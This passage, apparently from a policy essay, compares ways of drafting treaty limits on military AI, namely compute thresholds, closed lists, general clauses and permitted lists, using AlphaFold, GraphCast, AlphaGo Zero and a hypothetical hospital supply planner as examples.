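That may be too low. Google's DeepMind laboratory reported training AlphaFold 2 on 128 processor cores for about eleven days. At the chips' top speed this comes to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, and real training runs are slower. A similar calculation for DeepMind's weather model GraphCast, trained on 32 newer chips for about four weeks, gives at most 2 × 10²² FLOP. For AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play the board game Go better than any human, a 2018 estimate by OpenAI researchers works out to roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

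| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold (proteins) | 10²⁰ to 7 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| GraphCast (weather) | At most 2 × 10²² | Close to the line |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | About 2 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| GPT-4 (general) | Above 10²⁵ | Forbidden |

So one of the three narrow systems would clearly fall below the threshold, one might, and one would need permission from both governments. The draft would forbid none of them outright. AlphaGo Zero dates from 2017, and developers could probably match it today with far less compute. Research on particular applications would stay legal under the draft, so the compute needed to train narrow tools could keep falling while the compute needed to train general ones stayed the same.

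These three systems are civilian, and some military domains may need more compute. Aguirre points out that driving looks like a narrow task, but a self-driving car needs wide knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road. Campaign planning could be similar, in which case a strict compute limit would hold it back. The limit would restrict a program that recognizes tanks in photographs much less, and it would not restrict the route-finding part of ARTIV, which has no training run to measure.

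### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre thinks the worst risks come from systems that are high in autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at a task) all at once. Under his proposal, developers of such systems would be liable for any harm, whether or not they had been careless, and executives might face criminal charges. A developer could escape this stricter liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive. Two hard limits on compute would back up the liability rules: 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation. The second is about what 100,000 H100 chips can do, far more than a routing program would need.

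Aguirre expects compute limits to push companies to improve and specialize their smaller systems, and he welcomes that. He also thinks these narrow tools can be a source of national power. A general staff might therefore read his forecast as a warning that the limits would shift military competition to such tools.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same three properties. It rates a self-driving car that outperforms every human driver as a negligible risk for loss of control, because the car is not general. That rating seems right, but an army could put the same software in its supply trucks and run convoys day and night without risking drivers. This would endanger a rival even though the army kept full control of the software.

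Liability is also a weak restraint on governments, since a state that has just won a war is unlikely to pay damages to the loser. Aguirre also makes an exception to his own scheme, saying in a footnote that an expert AI system for virology should probably face tighter rules even if it is narrow and passive. He can name virology because people already know viruses are dangerous. For an unfamiliar military domain, his scheme would require the same foresight as a domain cap.

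### Compute limits for armies only

Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting compute for military AI alone, which would spare civilian developers. They hypothesize that compute tracks particular risks more closely in military systems than in AI generally, and propose testing this on autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. The figures for AlphaFold and GraphCast give some reason to doubt the hypothesis, as does the small language model that became about as persuasive as GPT-4o after further training. A fair test would have to compare systems within the same military task, and nobody seems to have published such a test.

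Even if the hypothesis holds, inspectors would need to know which systems are military. Fujimoto and Benz define these as systems that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. By that definition, Claude became a military system when US forces used it in Venezuela, so a limit on military compute would apply to a model that civilians also use to write software. If the limit covered only models trained by armies, an army could buy a civilian one.

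Timing is also a problem, because a developer uses the compute during training, but the army may not adopt the model until a year later. Inspectors who found the model in a headquarters could order the army to stop using it, but they would then be policing use and would lose the advantage of counting chips. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that it is technically hard to tell civilian applications from military ones.

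*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) avoids the question of which military domains are decisive by prohibiting all systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, whether "civilian or military". It lets states add their own domain-based rules, so a state worried about its rival's logistics software would have to rely on the rival to regulate itself.

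### Naming what is allowed

A list of permitted tools works the way many countries regulate medicines, where nobody may sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. Anything the drafters overlook stays illegal, whereas under a list of prohibitions it would stay legal.

When a list of permitted tools mistakenly omits a harmless one, the omission hurts patients, customers and small firms that can't afford a long application. Most of them have no part in the military rivalry, and they may never learn what they missed.

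A permitted list can still include a dangerous tool if the approving body misjudges what the tool could do. But the body has better information than the drafters of a closed list, because it can examine an actual program and the applicant has to explain what the program is for.

### A planner for 400 hospitals

Suppose a health ministry wants an AI system to distribute blood, oxygen and medicines among 400 hospitals. The system predicts shortages, chooses where to keep stocks, and reroutes trucks when a road closes. An army could use the same system to supply brigades. Under a full permitted list, the ministry would have to apply to a panel on which a rival state has a seat.

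If the planner would prevent 300 deaths a year and a war would kill 100,000 people, approving the planner would cause more deaths on average than it prevented if it raised the yearly chance of war by more than 0.3 percentage points. Nobody could measure a change that small. The rival's citizens would get none of the benefit and bear much of the risk, so the rival has a reason to refuse even if the added chance of war is one in a million. If the panel argues for eighteen months before approving the planner, 450 people will die whose deaths it could have prevented.

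Conditions on approval could help. The hospitals might need only 600 vehicles while the army has 2,000 trucks in the field, so the panel could approve a version limited to 600, with no link to military databases. A closed list could hardly be this precise, because its drafters would not know what the hospitals needed. But an army that took over the program in wartime could quickly remove the vehicle limit. The planner would also need updates. Requiring a new application for each update would leave the hospitals running old software, but if updates needed no approval, a later version could add the ability to plan around enemy attacks.

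The rule for what happens if the panel doesn't respond matters almost as much as its decisions. For training runs in the middle band, Scher and colleagues' draft requires written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors, so either can block a run by waiting. Article IV of another version, which accompanies the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats 30 days of silence as approval. The agency can extend that period any number of times, but the applicant can appeal against excessive delay.

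The hospital planner would probably take so little compute to train that neither version would require permission for it, because both apply their permitted lists only to larger training runs. An army could therefore build the same system without permission too.

### Who gives permission?

Many governments would object to asking foreigners which software their hospitals may run. Countries other than the United States and China would have a stronger objection, because those two would at first be the only members of the council that governs the MIRI agreement. Armies would also object because they would reveal their plans to a rival by applying to use a new planning tool.

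Defenders can reply that states already accept something similar for nuclear power. Scher and colleagues note that international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, and their draft offers a comparable bargain in which only members may own large clusters of AI chips. The precedent is weaker for armies, because nuclear inspections cover civilian reactors in countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while the recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons programs outside the system. Under a permitted list for military AI, those same powers would have to submit their most secret work to inspection.

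The other main objection is that inventors often find the best use of a technology by trying things nobody had planned, and a list can't include a use before someone has thought of it. Aguirre answers that waiting is safer, because people can still have the benefits once the technology is safe, whereas some disasters are permanent. He calls the regulators of aviation and medicines imperfect but vital, and he admits that slower medical progress is a real drawback. His argument is persuasive for superintelligence, the case he had in mind, but much less so for a hospital planner, because patients who die during the wait never get the benefits.

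A list of permitted tools that applied only to the armed forces would avoid most of these burdens on civilians. The health ministry could install its planner without approval, while the army would need approval before connecting the planner to its supply system. But the negotiators would again have to define the armed forces.

### Four ways to draft a limit

The table compares the two escapes with the closed list and the general clause.

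| Method | Decisive tools it misses | Harmless tools it blocks | Ease of checking | Speed of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Any in an unlisted domain | Civilian tools in listed domains | Varies by domain; fairly good where a reliable test exists | Slow; 27 months for the Novichok entries |
| General clause | None on paper; in practice, those nobody can detect or prove | Few, unless the parties read it broadly | Poor, because it depends on military secrets | New tools need no new text, but a dispute can last years |
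| Input limit | Those that need little or no training compute | Large civilian models | Good for big data centers, poor for small clusters | Immediate for urgent changes in the MIRI draft, but they lapse after 30 days unless both powers agree |
| Permitted list | Secret tools, and approved tools with an overlooked military use | Everything still waiting for approval | Easy once inspectors find a tool, hard before | One application at a time |

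Compute limits are easier to check, but this advantage shrinks as clusters get smaller. Scher and colleagues estimate that authorities could register clusters of 10,000 or more H100-class chips on the first day of an agreement, because such sites are large and draw a lot of power. Clusters of 1,000 chips would take until day 10, clusters of 100 until day 100, and clusters of 16 until the second year. The authorities would never register single chips. A laboratory training a narrow military tool might need only a small cluster of the kind that inspectors would find last.
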